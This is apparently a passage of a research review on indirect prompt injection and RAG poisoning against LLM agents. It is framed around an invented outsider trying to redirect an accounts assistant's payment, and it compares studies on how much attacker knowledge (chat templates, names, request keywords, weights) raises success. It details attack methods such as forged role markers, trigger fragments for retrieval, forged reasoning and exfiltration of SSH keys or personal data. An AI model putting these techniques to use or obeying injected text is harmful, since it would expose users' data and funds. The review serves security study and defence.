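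The attacker doesn't need to copy the format exactly. On GPT-5.2, fake records with the wrong punctuation succeeded in 35.8% to 43.3% of the tests that used JSON. Completeness mattered more. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, and incomplete ones 11.8% to 20.0%. An outsider who has seen how a similar assistant represents an email might therefore know enough to forge one.

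### The user's own messages

Strictly, an attack that arrives in the user's own message is direct injection. But the usual definition assumes that the user is the attacker, so it does not cover a user who pastes in somebody else's text. For example, the clerk might copy a confusing email from a supplier into the chat and ask the assistant to deal with it. The attacker's text is then part of the user's request and has the user's role, even though the clerk is honest.

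Researchers who study this situation usually mark the boundary between the trusted task and the outside text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), which tests ways of detecting injections, puts the outside text under a separate heading in the user's message. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) marks where a document begins and ends, and instructs the model in the system prompt to treat the document as untrusted. Under its rules, the document may provide evidence for an answer but may not change the request. But a clerk in a hurry would probably paste the email without marking it.

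Results in *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that where the attacker's text appears could matter a great deal. Without a defence, the simplest attack, which appends the attacker's task, succeeded 97% of the time when placed in the user's message and 2.8% of the time when placed in outside content. But the first figure comes from short language exercises and the second from AgentDojo's tool-using tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement.

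To use this route, the outsider has to know what the clerk is likely to paste, perhaps an email the clerk cannot easily understand. The clerk will probably see the text before pasting it, so the injection cannot be too obvious. If the clerk uploads a whole file instead, it may contain text that does not appear on the screen.

The attacker model should also include user messages when several people share one agent. In LivePI's group chats, for example, one person's message can make the agent use another person's mailbox or wallet. This resembles direct injection from the sender's side, but the victim is the mailbox or wallet owner, who typed nothing malicious.

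Attackers can also get text to the agent through shared memory, though more slowly. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, describes a 2025 attack called MINJA, in which the attacker has no direct access to the agent's memory and only sends the agent queries. The agent saves malicious records from these exchanges and may retrieve them in later conversations. According to *The Devil is in the Context*, an agent can retrieve a rule that came from an untrusted source and treat it as trusted guidance.

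An attacker who shares the agent with other users can also see how it answers, and so can test attacks beforehand, which the outsider in the accounts case can't do. However, this attacker needs an account on the system and gains much less if the system keeps each user's memory separate.

### Documents in a RAG store

A RAG system may search a collection of documents from many authors. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages as public ways to get text into this collection, and company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports as private ones. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* observes that models often treat retrieved text as trusted because it comes through the system's own search. A single planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, whereas an email normally reaches one mailbox.

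An outsider who cannot write to the company's document store might still get text into it through an employee. If an accounts clerk saves the outsider's emailed invoice in a shared folder that the system indexes, the invoice becomes an internal document. If the system labels everything in that folder as trusted, the invoice is labelled trusted even though it came from outside. *The Devil is in the Context* lists mislabelled sources, along with insiders, among the cases that source labels cannot handle.

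Most research on this channel gives the attacker what Tran and colleagues call insert-only access. The attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete the ones already there. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, express the addition formally. If D is the original store and D_poi is the set of planted documents, the system afterwards searches

D′ = D ∪ D_poi

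Everything in D is still present. In the accounts case, the store would hold both the supplier's real record and the outsider's document, and the assistant might retrieve both and detect that the account numbers differ.

Attackers who rely on false information may therefore need enough documents to outweigh the true ones. A retriever returns a fixed number of documents, k. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that an attacker with more than k/2 matching documents can supply the majority of what the model reads, and one with k can supply all of it. Some defences, such as *RAGSentinel* (2026), assume that planted documents make up less than half of those retrieved. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) typically allows its attacker between one and five documents when the system retrieves ten, so an attacker who got all five retrieved would violate that assumption.

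An injected instruction can succeed without outweighing the other nine documents, because the model only has to follow it once and those documents may contain nothing that contradicts it.

Insert-only access describes emailed invoices, product reviews and support tickets well, because the sender can add one but cannot change anybody else's. It describes a wiki poorly, because an editor can also rewrite existing articles. *InceptionRAG* (2026) rules out changes to existing documents but mentions Wikipedia editing as a realistic route. *DenialRAG* allows its attacker to insert or modify a document. The attacker in *RAG Safety* (2025) can inspect and modify the entire store, a knowledge graph (a collection of facts about how things are related). *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves open whether a real deployment would let an attacker add documents at all.

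An attacker who can write to the store but not use the system is hard to place in formal attacker models for RAG. Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can see inside the system's components and whether they know some of its training data or documents. This gives four types: the unaware observer, the aware observer, the unaware insider and the aware insider. Even the weakest, the unaware observer, can send queries and see the answers, which neither the accounts outsider nor the attacker in *Confundo* (2026) can do. The *Confundo* attacker knows nothing about the system's design and can only prepare documents for it to collect.

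Tran and colleagues come closer by describing access to the document store, the retriever and the model separately, so an attacker can have insert-only access to the store and other levels of access to the retriever and the model. Like Shi and colleagues, they use "gray-box" for attackers who have extra access, such as to the model's token probabilities.

Arzanipour and colleagues count a poisoning attack as successful once the retriever returns at least one planted document for the chosen query q*:

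R(q*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅

Here R is the retriever. Success by this measure is easier to achieve than success by an agent's attack success rate, because the agent may retrieve the outsider's document and still pay the right account. Figures based on the two measures are not comparable.

How much the attacker knows also varies more across RAG papers than their labels suggest. The black-box attacker in *TriShieldRAG* knows only the question they want to affect. *Cordon-MAS* also describes its attacker's knowledge as black-box, but it is close to grey-box, because the attacker knows the type of retriever, the steps that prepare documents for it and the model family, but not the weights. Knowing the preparation steps can help because many systems cut long documents into pieces, and an injection may fail if it is split between two of them. The attacker in *RAGSentinel* knows the retriever's family,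 the subject of the store and that a defence may be present.

Nearly all of these attackers know the question in advance or choose it themselves. This helps them a great deal, because a retriever ranks documents by how closely they match the question. The accounts outsider can predict that someone will ask about the supplier's payment, but not how they will word the question.

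## How can an attack work when the user's request is unknown?

The outsider has to write the email before the clerk asks the assistant for anything. The email therefore has to work for as many different requests as possible, whatever invoices and records are in the prompt.

### Expected success

Shi and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the injection

x\*_adv = argmax over x_adv of E[ A( M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv)), d_priv ) ]

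- x_user is drawn from P(x_user), which describes how often users make each kind of request.
- d_priv is drawn from P(d_priv), which describes the private data likely to be in the prompt.
- M(combine(…)) is again the model's output.
- A is a scoring function. It equals 1 if the output contains the function call that the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise.
- E is the average over both distributions. Since each score is 0 or 1, the average is the probability of success.
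- argmax selects the injection with the highest average.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the clerk's requests concern payments and 70% are for summaries. An injection written for payment requests succeeds on 20% of those and 1% of the summaries, so its expected success rate is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 6.7%. A more general injection that succeeds on 8% of both kinds is slightly better overall, though much worse on payment requests. If the outsider learned that half of the requests concerned payments, the specialised injection would be better, at 10.5%.

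### Invented examples in place of real ones

The attacker can't calculate this average, because both distributions are unknown. Shi and colleagues also point out that secrets come in too many formats to list. Their attacker instead invents N conversations, each with a request and some private data, and looks for the injection that fails on the fewest of them:

L(x_adv) = (1/N) × (number of invented conversations in which A = 0)

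The attacker draws the invented conversations from a substitute distribution, P̂, and hopes it is close to the real one. The outsider could build P̂ by imagining a few hundred accounts clerks, with plausible suppliers and invoices.

For each scenario, the Gemini team generated 2,000 prompts, each with its own conversation history and secret, such as a passport number. The team tuned injections on random batches from one part of this set, to avoid overfitting to a few examples, and tested them on 500 prompts from another part. Producing a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

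However, every prompt in a scenario had the same system instructions and the same user request, such as summarising the latest email. The formula averages over both private data and user requests, but the tests averaged only over private data. They are good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the secret or the earlier conversation, but not that one injection works across many requests.

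A mismatch between the requests an attacker invents for testing and the ones users really make can distort the measured success rate much more than chance does. With 500 test prompts, a measured success rate of 70% has a standard error of only about two percentage points. But if 30% of real requests are of a kind the attacker never imagined, and the injection fails on all of those, an injection that works on 80% of the invented requests might work on only 56% of the real ones. Testing more invented requests of the same kinds would not reveal this.

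The attacker also needs a substitute for the model. Shi and colleagues ran injections they had tuned on Gemini 2.0 against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When they tuned new injections on Gemini 2.5 itself, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario and 53.6% in another. These figures come from different test sets, but they suggest that an outsider who tests attacks on an older model could badly misjudge how well they will work, as could a defender who tests only old attacks.

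### What the agent supplies

The attacker doesn't need much of the missing information because the agent already has it. In the Gemini tests, the injection only has to identify the kind of information the attacker wants. It never contains the passport number, which the model copies from its own prompt into the function call.

The same applies to the tool schemas, which are also in the prompt. In the accounts case, the outsider has to supply their own account number and a plausible reason to use it. The assistant can find the supplier's name, the amount due and the format of a draft payment for itself.

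Tools can also provide information that is not yet in the prompt. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent a tool that lists the user's contacts, and planted an email meant to make the agent send a phishing link to all of them. The attacker knew none of the contacts' addresses. With GPT-4o as the model, at least 92% of the attempts succeeded in every version of this test.

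The model does not always fill in missing details correctly. Many of the Gemini team's injections used a placeholder for the secret and told the model to replace it, but the model often sent the placeholder itself, so the attacker would have received a useless email. With every attack method, 65-character password reset tokens were also harder to steal than passport or social security numbers of ten characters or fewer, probably because the tokens are longer.

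### Getting the search to return the text

An attack still fails if the agent never reads the injection. The Gemini tests assume it does, but an assistant with thousands of emails to choose from will open only a few.

Many systems choose which documents to retrieve with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system also converts the user's request into a vector and returns the K documents whose vectors are closest to the request's vector. Chang and colleagues planted a bare instruction in 11 public document collections, the largest containing 8.8 million documents, and ran 100 ordinary queries on each. The instruction never appeared in the top five results.

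This test puts the attacker at a disadvantage because the instruction was unrelated to the queries. The outsider's email would at least discuss a supplier and an invoice. But general relevance may not be enough to get an email retrieved. Messages in an earlier email attack began with ordinary company information to make them easier to find, but Chang and colleagues found that almost none were retrieved in their setting.

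Their solution is to write the planted text in two parts. A short "trigger fragment", x, makes the search return the text, and an "attack fragment", D_adv, carries the instruction. The idea of two parts is older. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the same division in PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that planted false answers. For a user's query q and an embedding model E, the attacker tries to maximise

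f(x) = sim( E(q), E(x‖D_adv) )

where sim is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The search returns the planted text if f(x) is higher than the score of the K-th best legitimate document.

The attacker can add one document but cannot see the rest of the collection, the retriever's parameters or the language model's. They can send text to the embedding model through its public interface and get vectors back. Chang and colleagues call this a black-box setting. But the formula contains the query, q, so the attacker has to know it, or a close approximation, before building the trigger fragment. The method does not help the attacker predict that query.

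Within these limits, the attack worked well. A fragment of five to ten tokens was enough for nearly perfect retrieval on seven of the collections, and building one with OpenAI's embedding model cost about $0.21 per query. The size of the collection made no visible difference. Success depended on how closely the legitimate documents matched the query. On one collection, the fifth-best legitimate document had an average similarity of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. The outsider would therefore find it harder to reach a clerk whose mailbox is full of genuine emails about the same supplier's payments.

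The attacker may not need the exact wording of the query. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the queries, retrieval fell by less than 10% on most collections. Agents in their email tests often rewrote the user's question before searching, and the search still returned the planted email almost every time. Knowing the embedding model mattered more. Fragments built with a small Qwen model worked 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, but fragments built with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

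For the full attack, the researchers used one person's mailbox from the Enron emails, a public collection of real business correspondence. They had Claude Sonnet 4 generate ten questions the mailbox's owner might ask, planted one malicious email for each, and ran every test five times. The most serious goal was to make the agent run a program that would steal SSH keys, which let a person log in to other computers.

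The attack succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced, when several agents shared the work. It succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time when a single GPT-4o agent had the same tools. The search returned the malicious email in nearly every run of both systems, so the difference arose after retrieval. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because it came from another agent, and never saw the email that led to it.

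The 80% version also included the user's question word for word, and with the trigger fragment alone the rate was 72%. The study shows that a planted email can get through a realistic search and cause serious harm, but its attacker knew much more about the request than the accounts outsider does.

### Known and unknown questions

The attacker in *MIRAGE* does not know what users will ask, which is closer to the outsider's position. They start with a genuine document, such as a financial report, and choose a fact in it to falsify. A language model then invents questions about that fact in the style of six kinds of user, including a novice, a critic and an expert. The attacker works these questions into a false document and revises it using a substitute retriever and a substitute language model. The approach is the same as the Gemini team's, except that invented questions replace the real distribution.

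The researchers tested each document on a real question that they had not used to create it. They ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, with GPT-4o mini answering the questions. The published success rates count only the trials in which the search returned the false document. The last column below multiplies each success rate by the rate at which the search returned the document, which gives the share of all trials in which the attack worked.

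| Collection | What the attacker falsified | Search returned the document | Model misled when it did | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | One fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
| Financial reports | One fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 96% |
| News events | One fact | 100% | 74.8% | 75% |
| Biomedical papers | Facts throughout a document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 19% |
| Financial reports | Facts throughout a document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17% |
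| News events | Facts throughout a document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 16% |

The attack lost most of its strength when one document had to cover questions about many facts. In the easier test, the attacker didn't know how the question would be worded, but could count on somebody asking about the chosen fact because the researchers selected the test question to match it. The outsider is in a similar position if they can be sure the clerk will ask about a particular supplier's payment, but in a worse one if the clerk might ask about anything.

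The false documents in *MIRAGE* also depended less on the search system than the trigger fragments did. The main tests used one embedding model to build the documents and a different one to search for them. On the biomedical papers, adding a keyword search reduced single-fact retrieval from 75.7% to 73.8%, and re-ranking the results with another model reduced it to 72.6%. Chang and colleagues did not test either measure. Readable sentences on the right subject may work across search systems better than tokens chosen to suit one model, although the two studies used different document collections.

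In *ToxicRAG*, where the attacker knows the exact questions in advance, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time, depending on the collection and on which of four small language models answered. These results are weak evidence of how much knowing the question helps, because retrieval was too easy. In one test, the researchers placed 100 false documents in an index with only 115 to 127 genuine passages, so nearly half the index was false. The search returned at least one false document for every question, counting even those the attacker had written for a different question.

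The test with 9,139 genuine passages was harder, and the search returned a false document for 66% of the questions. PoisonedRAG, which puts the known question at the start of its text, reached 88% but misled the models only 34% to 43% of the time, compared with 61% to 63% for the *ToxicRAG* documents. The text that a search ranks highest is not always the one that works best on the model. In *MIRAGE*, when the researchers began to revise documents for persuasiveness as well as retrieval, the retrieval rate on the biomedical papers fell from 80.3% to 75.7%, while the share of all trials that succeeded rose from 49% to 59%.

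Both attacks plant false statements, so they need the model to accept a claim rather than follow an instruction. Their success rates after retrieval therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an injected command would work. Their retrieval rates are more relevant to the outsider, since the search has to return the email whether it contains a false statement or a command.

An attacker who could see the system's responses could rely less on invented questions or substitute models. *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the question but nothing about the system's components. This attacker repeatedly adds documents and asks the live system the question, using each success or failure to train a model that writes better documents. An insider who uses the same assistant might manage this, but the outsider could not.

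### From retrieval to a draft payment

The outsider's chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, if retrieved) × P(completed, if obeyed)

As an invented example, suppose the assistant has a 0.3 chance of retrieving the outsider's email, a 0.1 chance of following the instruction after reading the email, and a 0.8 chance of then completing the draft payment without an error or a blocked tool call. The attack's overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024, or 2.4%. An outsider who sent similar emails to 1,000 such companies would expect about 24 successes.

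If the outsider learns that the clerk has the assistant summarise all new mail every day, the chance of retrieval rises to nearly 1, and the product to about 8%. The outsider no longer needs a trigger fragment, because the assistant selects emails by date rather than by similarity to a question. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming requests of this kind, because such requests remove the hardest step. The criticism is fair if the results are meant to apply to every agent, but the assumption is accurate for the many people who do ask for a summary of their new mail.

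Knowing about the daily summary might help the outsider less than this suggests, because the assistant may be less likely to draft a payment when the clerk has asked only for a summary. If that lowered the chance of obedience from 0.1 to 0.03, the product would again be 2.4% (1 × 0.03 × 0.8).

The email's wording can also affect both stages. In the multi-agent test on GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 58% of the time when the bare instruction was placed directly in the agent's context, and 80% of the time when the agent had to find the version with the trigger fragment and the user's question. Each figure comes from only 50 runs, so part of this gap could be chance. Still, a tester who measures retrieval with one text and obedience with another cannot safely multiply the two results.

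## How much does each piece of knowledge help the attacker?

The direct way to measure how much a piece of knowledge helps the attacker is to run the same attack with and without it and compare the success rates. Researchers have done this for names, the user's request, the model's input format and the model's weights, though often on models that are no longer the strongest.

### The names of the user and the model

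One such test uses AgentDojo, which several later studies build on. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office with email, a calendar and shared files. Together, the four settings have 74 tools and 97 user tasks, some of which take as many as 18 tool calls. The bank's 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals combine to make 144 of the 629 test cases. Debenedetti and colleagues put the injections in text that the agent has to read for the user's task, so the benchmark measures how often an agent obeys an injection, not how often it finds one.

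Debenedetti and colleagues' standard attack is a message asking the agent to do something else before the user's task. The message can address the model by name and give the user's name as its sender. They tried it on GPT-4o with correct names, incorrect names and generic wording. The 2025 study *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* ran the same comparison on GPT-4o in a banking setting, where the attacker wanted the agent to email out personal details such as the user's balance and address.

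| Names in the injection | AgentDojo | Personal-data study |
|---|---|---|
| None (generic wording) | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Right user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Right model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both right | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

On AgentDojo, using the right names raised the attack's success rate by only 1.9 percentage points. That gain could be chance, because a success rate measured on 629 cases has a standard error of about two points. Using a wrong name lowered the success rate by about 22 points, which is far too much to be chance.

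An attacker who is unsure of the names therefore risks a large loss for a small gain. Let p be the chance that both names are right, and suppose that any mistake lowers the success rate to about 23.5%. Using the names pays only if

47.7p + 23.5(1 − p) > 45.8

which requires p to be above 0.92. The accounts outsider knows the clerk's name but may be guessing at the model, so generic wording would be the safer choice.

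The personal-data study's figures, by contrast, give a threshold of about 0.28 in the same calculation, so even a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right would be worth making. But these figures probably rest on far fewer cases than AgentDojo's. The study's main experiment crossed 16 user tasks with four versions of the attacker's goal, giving 64 combinations. If the name test used the same 64, the gain from both names is two or three extra successes, and the loss from a wrong name is one failure. AgentDojo is the better evidence on wrong guesses, although the loss may depend on what the attacker asks for.

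Wording mattered more than the right names. When Debenedetti and colleagues counted the best of four differently worded attacks for each case, success rose by about another 10 points. Injections near the end of a tool's output did best, succeeding up to 70% of the time on average. An attacker can vary wording and position without inside knowledge, but needs feedback to tell which wording suits a particular case.

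A search for repeats of the name test on newer models found none. Both results therefore describe a 2024 model, and current models may react to names differently.

### Keywords from the user's request

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on the value of knowing the request. It tested agents on 15 tasks from investment banking, law and consulting, each with a shared workspace of 115 to 328 files, plus email, chat and a calendar. The attacker, such as a colleague or collaborator, can add files to the workspace but does not know which files the agent will open.

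One experiment compared attackers who knew three or four keywords from the user's request, such as the name of a company and the type of analysis, with attackers who didn't. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pick up these keywords from ordinary workplace conversation. Attackers who knew them could name the planted files after the task and fit the text to it, while the others had to use generic names. Each model faced 20 attacks of each kind.

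| Model | Agent read the injection, with keywords | Without | Attack succeeded, with keywords | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 60% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| All four | 95% | 86% | 53% | 48% |

In total, 42 of 80 attacks succeeded with the keywords and 38 of 80 without them. This difference could easily be chance, especially because Yang and colleagues ran each attack only once.

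If the gain is real, it seems to come from getting the injection read. In runs where the agent read the injection, the attack succeeded 55% of the time both with the keywords (42 of 76) and without them (38 of 69). Of the three probabilities that make up the outsider's chance of success, the keywords raised the chance of retrieval and left the chance of obedience unchanged. They would add little against an assistant that summarises every new email.

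A larger comparison in the same benchmark also suggests a modest effect. In these attacks, the user asks the agent to run a script without knowing that the attacker controls it, so the agent is sure to find it. Across twelve models, task-specific scripts succeeded 81% of the time, and generic scripts with the same kinds of goal succeeded 73% of the time. Only the attacker with task-specific scripts knew the keywords, though that attacker also replaced a script the user already meant to use.

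Where the attacker can put the injection may matter more than what they know. Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the user's entire request and had watched the agent do the task once, but who had to hide the injection in an existing file that the agent had opened. This attacker never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra and succeeded 10% of the time against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attacker who knew only the keywords but could add new files succeeded 50% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 75% against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

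The agent read the injections in existing files in only 20% to 60% of runs, perhaps because the workspaces' Word and PDF documents average 43 pages and an agent may read only part of one. The extra knowledge itself did not hurt the attacker, who could still have added a new file if allowed to, but it did not make up for the worse placement.

Some models largely resisted an attacker who knew the keywords. When the attacker planted text asking the agent to carry out the harmful action directly, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did so, although they read the text in 80% to 100% of runs. When the attacker planted text telling the agent to run the attacker's script instead, the attack still failed against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra but succeeded 20% of the time against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

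### The chat template

A model's chat template is the set of role markers that the harness puts around each message. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) measured what an attacker gains by knowing the template. The attack forges the markers inside a tool's output, so that part of it looks like a message from the developer or the user. The attacker cannot see the user's request or the agent's prompts.

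The tests covered six open-weight models, whose templates are public, on three of AgentDojo's four settings. They also used InjecAgent, an older benchmark in which the model receives a single tool result containing the injection. The figures for the wrong template are averages of the published results for every mismatched pair of model and template.

| Benchmark | Plain text | Another model's template | The model's own template |
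|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5% | 9% | 32% |
| InjecAgent | 15% | 11% | 46% |

Knowing the right template raised the attack's success rate by about 30 percentage points, far more than knowing the right names did. The gain varied by model. On InjecAgent, success against GLM-4.5 rose from zero to 57%, while success against Grok-2 barely changed. Chang, Jun and Lee suggest that Grok-2's template separates the roles too weakly for forged markers to have much effect.

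A wrong template could do worse than plain text. On InjecAgent, plain text succeeded half the time against Llama-4, and the six wrong templates succeeded between 14% and 41% of the time. The closer a template was to the model's own, the better it worked. An attacker who doesn't know which model they face can combine several templates in one injection. On AgentDojo, this beat plain text on all three models tested and gave steadier results than one template chosen at random.

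Companies keep the templates of their closed models secret, but a template from the same company's open-weight model can be a good substitute. On AgentDojo, the template of OpenAI's gpt-oss raised attack success against GPT-4o from 6% to 40%, and Grok-2's template raised it against Grok-3 from 8% to 37%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 added only two percentage points. An outsider who knows which company made the clerk's model may therefore get much of the benefit of knowing its template.

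The same study has indirect evidence on tool names. In one variant, Chang, Jun and Lee added a forged tool call to the injection. The forged call used the actual tool names on InjecAgent, where they assume the attacker knows them, but not on AgentDojo. Across the five models tested with this variant, it raised average attack success by about 7 points on InjecAgent and 9 points on AgentDojo. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the forged call was effective even without the actual names.

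### Why form can matter more than facts

Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion offers an explanation. They planted a command in a Wikipedia article that an agent had to summarise, and success rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as a user's words. The command was the same in all 1,000 attempts, while the text around it came in 212 versions. Some stated outright that the command came from the user, others imitated the role markers of various models, and 30 gave no sign of a role. None of the versions added any information about the user or the task.

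Versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the 5% that sounded most like a user. The researchers therefore checked whether this claim alone explained the successes. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from the claimed role and the probability that the model's activations assigned to the user role. The coefficient on that probability was 6.0, so increasing the probability by 0.2 multiplied the odds of success by e^1.2, or about 3.3, with the claimed role held fixed.

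The style of an argument also mattered far more than its content, and removing that style made the success rate collapse. In a separate jailbreaking test, Ye and colleagues planted text that imitated the model's reasoning. It succeeded 63% of the time with a plausible justification and 60% with an absurd one, such as the colour of the user's shirt.

Imitating that style requires some knowledge, since the model that wrote the forged reasoning was first given examples of the target's reasoning. An attacker could collect such examples from any copy of the model that shows its reasoning, without learning anything about the victim. In a test on agents, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, and adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%.

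These findings may help explain why a wrong name hurt the attack more than the right name helped it in AgentDojo's test. A message that already sounds like the user gains little from the right name, while a wrong name suggests that the message was meant for somebody else. No experiment described here tests that explanation directly, and the 1,000 agent attempts used only one command and one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b. The confusion is not limited to that model, however. In four models, text written in the style of a user still registered as user text with a probability of 76% to 88% when the markers labelled it as tool output.

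### The weights and the exact task

Hofer and colleagues varied whether the attacker had the model's weights and whether the attacker knew the user's exact task, both of which the grey-box attacker lacks. They compared two automated ways of writing an injection on 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, using five tasks and four goals from each of AgentDojo's settings.

The first method, GCG, needs the model's weights. It surrounds the attacker's goal with 30 extra tokens and replaces them over 800 steps, using gradients to choose replacements that make the model more likely to agree. The result is a readable request surrounded by what looks like gibberish. The second method, TAP, needs only query access. One language model writes several injections, the target agent responds to them, and another model scores the responses. The first model then revises the most promising injections.

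Each method had two versions. In the first, the attacker knew the exact task and the contents of the agent's environment, and wrote an injection for that case alone. In the second, called "task-universal", the attacker developed one reusable wrapper on 18 training pairs from the office, Slack and bank settings. Hofer and colleagues then tested the wrapper on all 80 pairs, including those from the travel agency setting, which the attacker had never seen.

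| Target | Method | Exact task known | Task-universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Gradients | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Search, with GPT-5 writing | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Search, with GPT-5-mini writing | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | Search, with GPT-5 writing | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | Search, with GPT-5-mini writing | 2.8% | 0.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, attacks that searched without the weights succeeded almost twice as often as attacks that used gradients. Having the weights can't be a disadvantage, since an attacker who has them can also run the search. But the gradients seem to have contributed nothing. When Hofer and colleagues chose the replacement tokens at random and kept the rest of the procedure, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on two of the settings, compared with 25% with gradients.

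The gradient method was also slower, taking about 22 hours on a high-end chip to develop one task-universal injection, compared with 2.4 hours for search. Hofer and colleagues blame the method's instability under reasonable computing budgets, so a larger budget or a better algorithm might make the weights more useful. The weights also let an attacker test injections privately on an exact copy of the model, which this comparison leaves out.

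How much it helped to know the exact task depended on which model wrote the injections. It made no real difference with GPT-5. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, injections against Qwen3-4B succeeded 36.6% of the time with the exact task and 10.7% without it. Knowing the task apparently made up for a lack of skill, because the weaker model could fit an injection to one case but could not find wording that worked across many. If that holds for other models, keeping the user's request secret will offer less protection as attackers get access to models that write better injections.

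Attacks against GPT-5, a frontier model at the time, succeeded about 5% of the time on average, but the methods differed in how many pairs they succeeded on at least once. Hofer and colleagues ran each method four times from different starting points. At least one of the four task-universal runs succeeded on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the runs given the exact task. An attacker who could send several different emails would therefore have a better chance of success than the average.

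The attacks that worked on GPT-5 also differed in approach from those that worked on Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that claimed to be an administrator's order. GPT-5 usually ignored such orders or asked the user for more details. It was more vulnerable to injections that looked like an expected part of the task. In one case, the user had asked the agent to read a bill, and the injection was written as the bill's payment instructions. GPT-5 noted that the account number looked unusual and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan.

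The accounts outsider could write an injection like that without knowing the clerk's exact request, because knowing that the clerk deals with bills is enough. An attacker who knows less than that may fail more often. The task-universal attack on GPT-5 still worked on new combinations of tasks within the three familiar settings, but its success rate fell to zero on the travel agency. That setting may have been harder, since a plain instruction almost never worked there on Qwen3-4B either. Still, the pattern suggests that knowing the general kind of work can help an attacker more than knowing the details of one request.

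### Query access and transfer

In both versions of the search attack, the writer sees the agent's response, its tool calls and a score after each attempt, feedback that the outsider would not have. A plain instruction without search succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack setting, 20% in the bank setting and almost never in the other two, or roughly 11% overall. Search raised this to 45% on Qwen3-4B, but feedback does not explain all of the increase, because the first injection that GPT-5 wrote often worked. An outsider could get a first draft from a good model without access to the clerk's assistant.

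Zhang and colleagues ran a test with VeriGrey's monitoring switched off. This test isolates one kind of feedback more directly, but only for a tester who already knows the user's request.

An attacker who can't query the target might practise on another model instead. Hofer and colleagues took gradient-optimised injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time against larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The task-universal version did somewhat better against Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeding 7.7% of the time. The weights of a small open-weight model therefore helped little against frontier models from other companies.

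But Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only for the gradient-made strings, which came from a single source model. The readable injections that search produced might transfer better. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks that succeeded against the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

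### Ranking by measured value

These experiments used different models, attacks and goals, so any ranking is approximate. A gain of 30 points on an open-weight model from 2025 is weak evidence of the gain on a model that resists nearly every attack. The largest gap in the evidence concerns the system prompt. Not being able to see it is part of what makes an attacker grey-box, yet none of these studies compared attackers who had its exact wording with attackers who did not.

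| Knowledge or access | Measured effect on success | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | About +27 to +31 points if right; −4 to +4 if wrong | Six open-weight models |
| User's exact request | +26 points with a weaker model writing the injection; no gain with a stronger one | Qwen3-4B |
| Keywords from the request | +5 points, possibly chance | Four models from 2026 |
| Names of the user and the model | +2 to +4 points if both right; −2 to −23 if one is wrong | GPT-4o |
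| Weights | No gain from gradients over search | Qwen3-4B |
| Feedback on tool calls | Positive, but not measured on a comparable scale | VeriGrey's test agents |
| Defence in use | Depends on the defence | No single figure applies |
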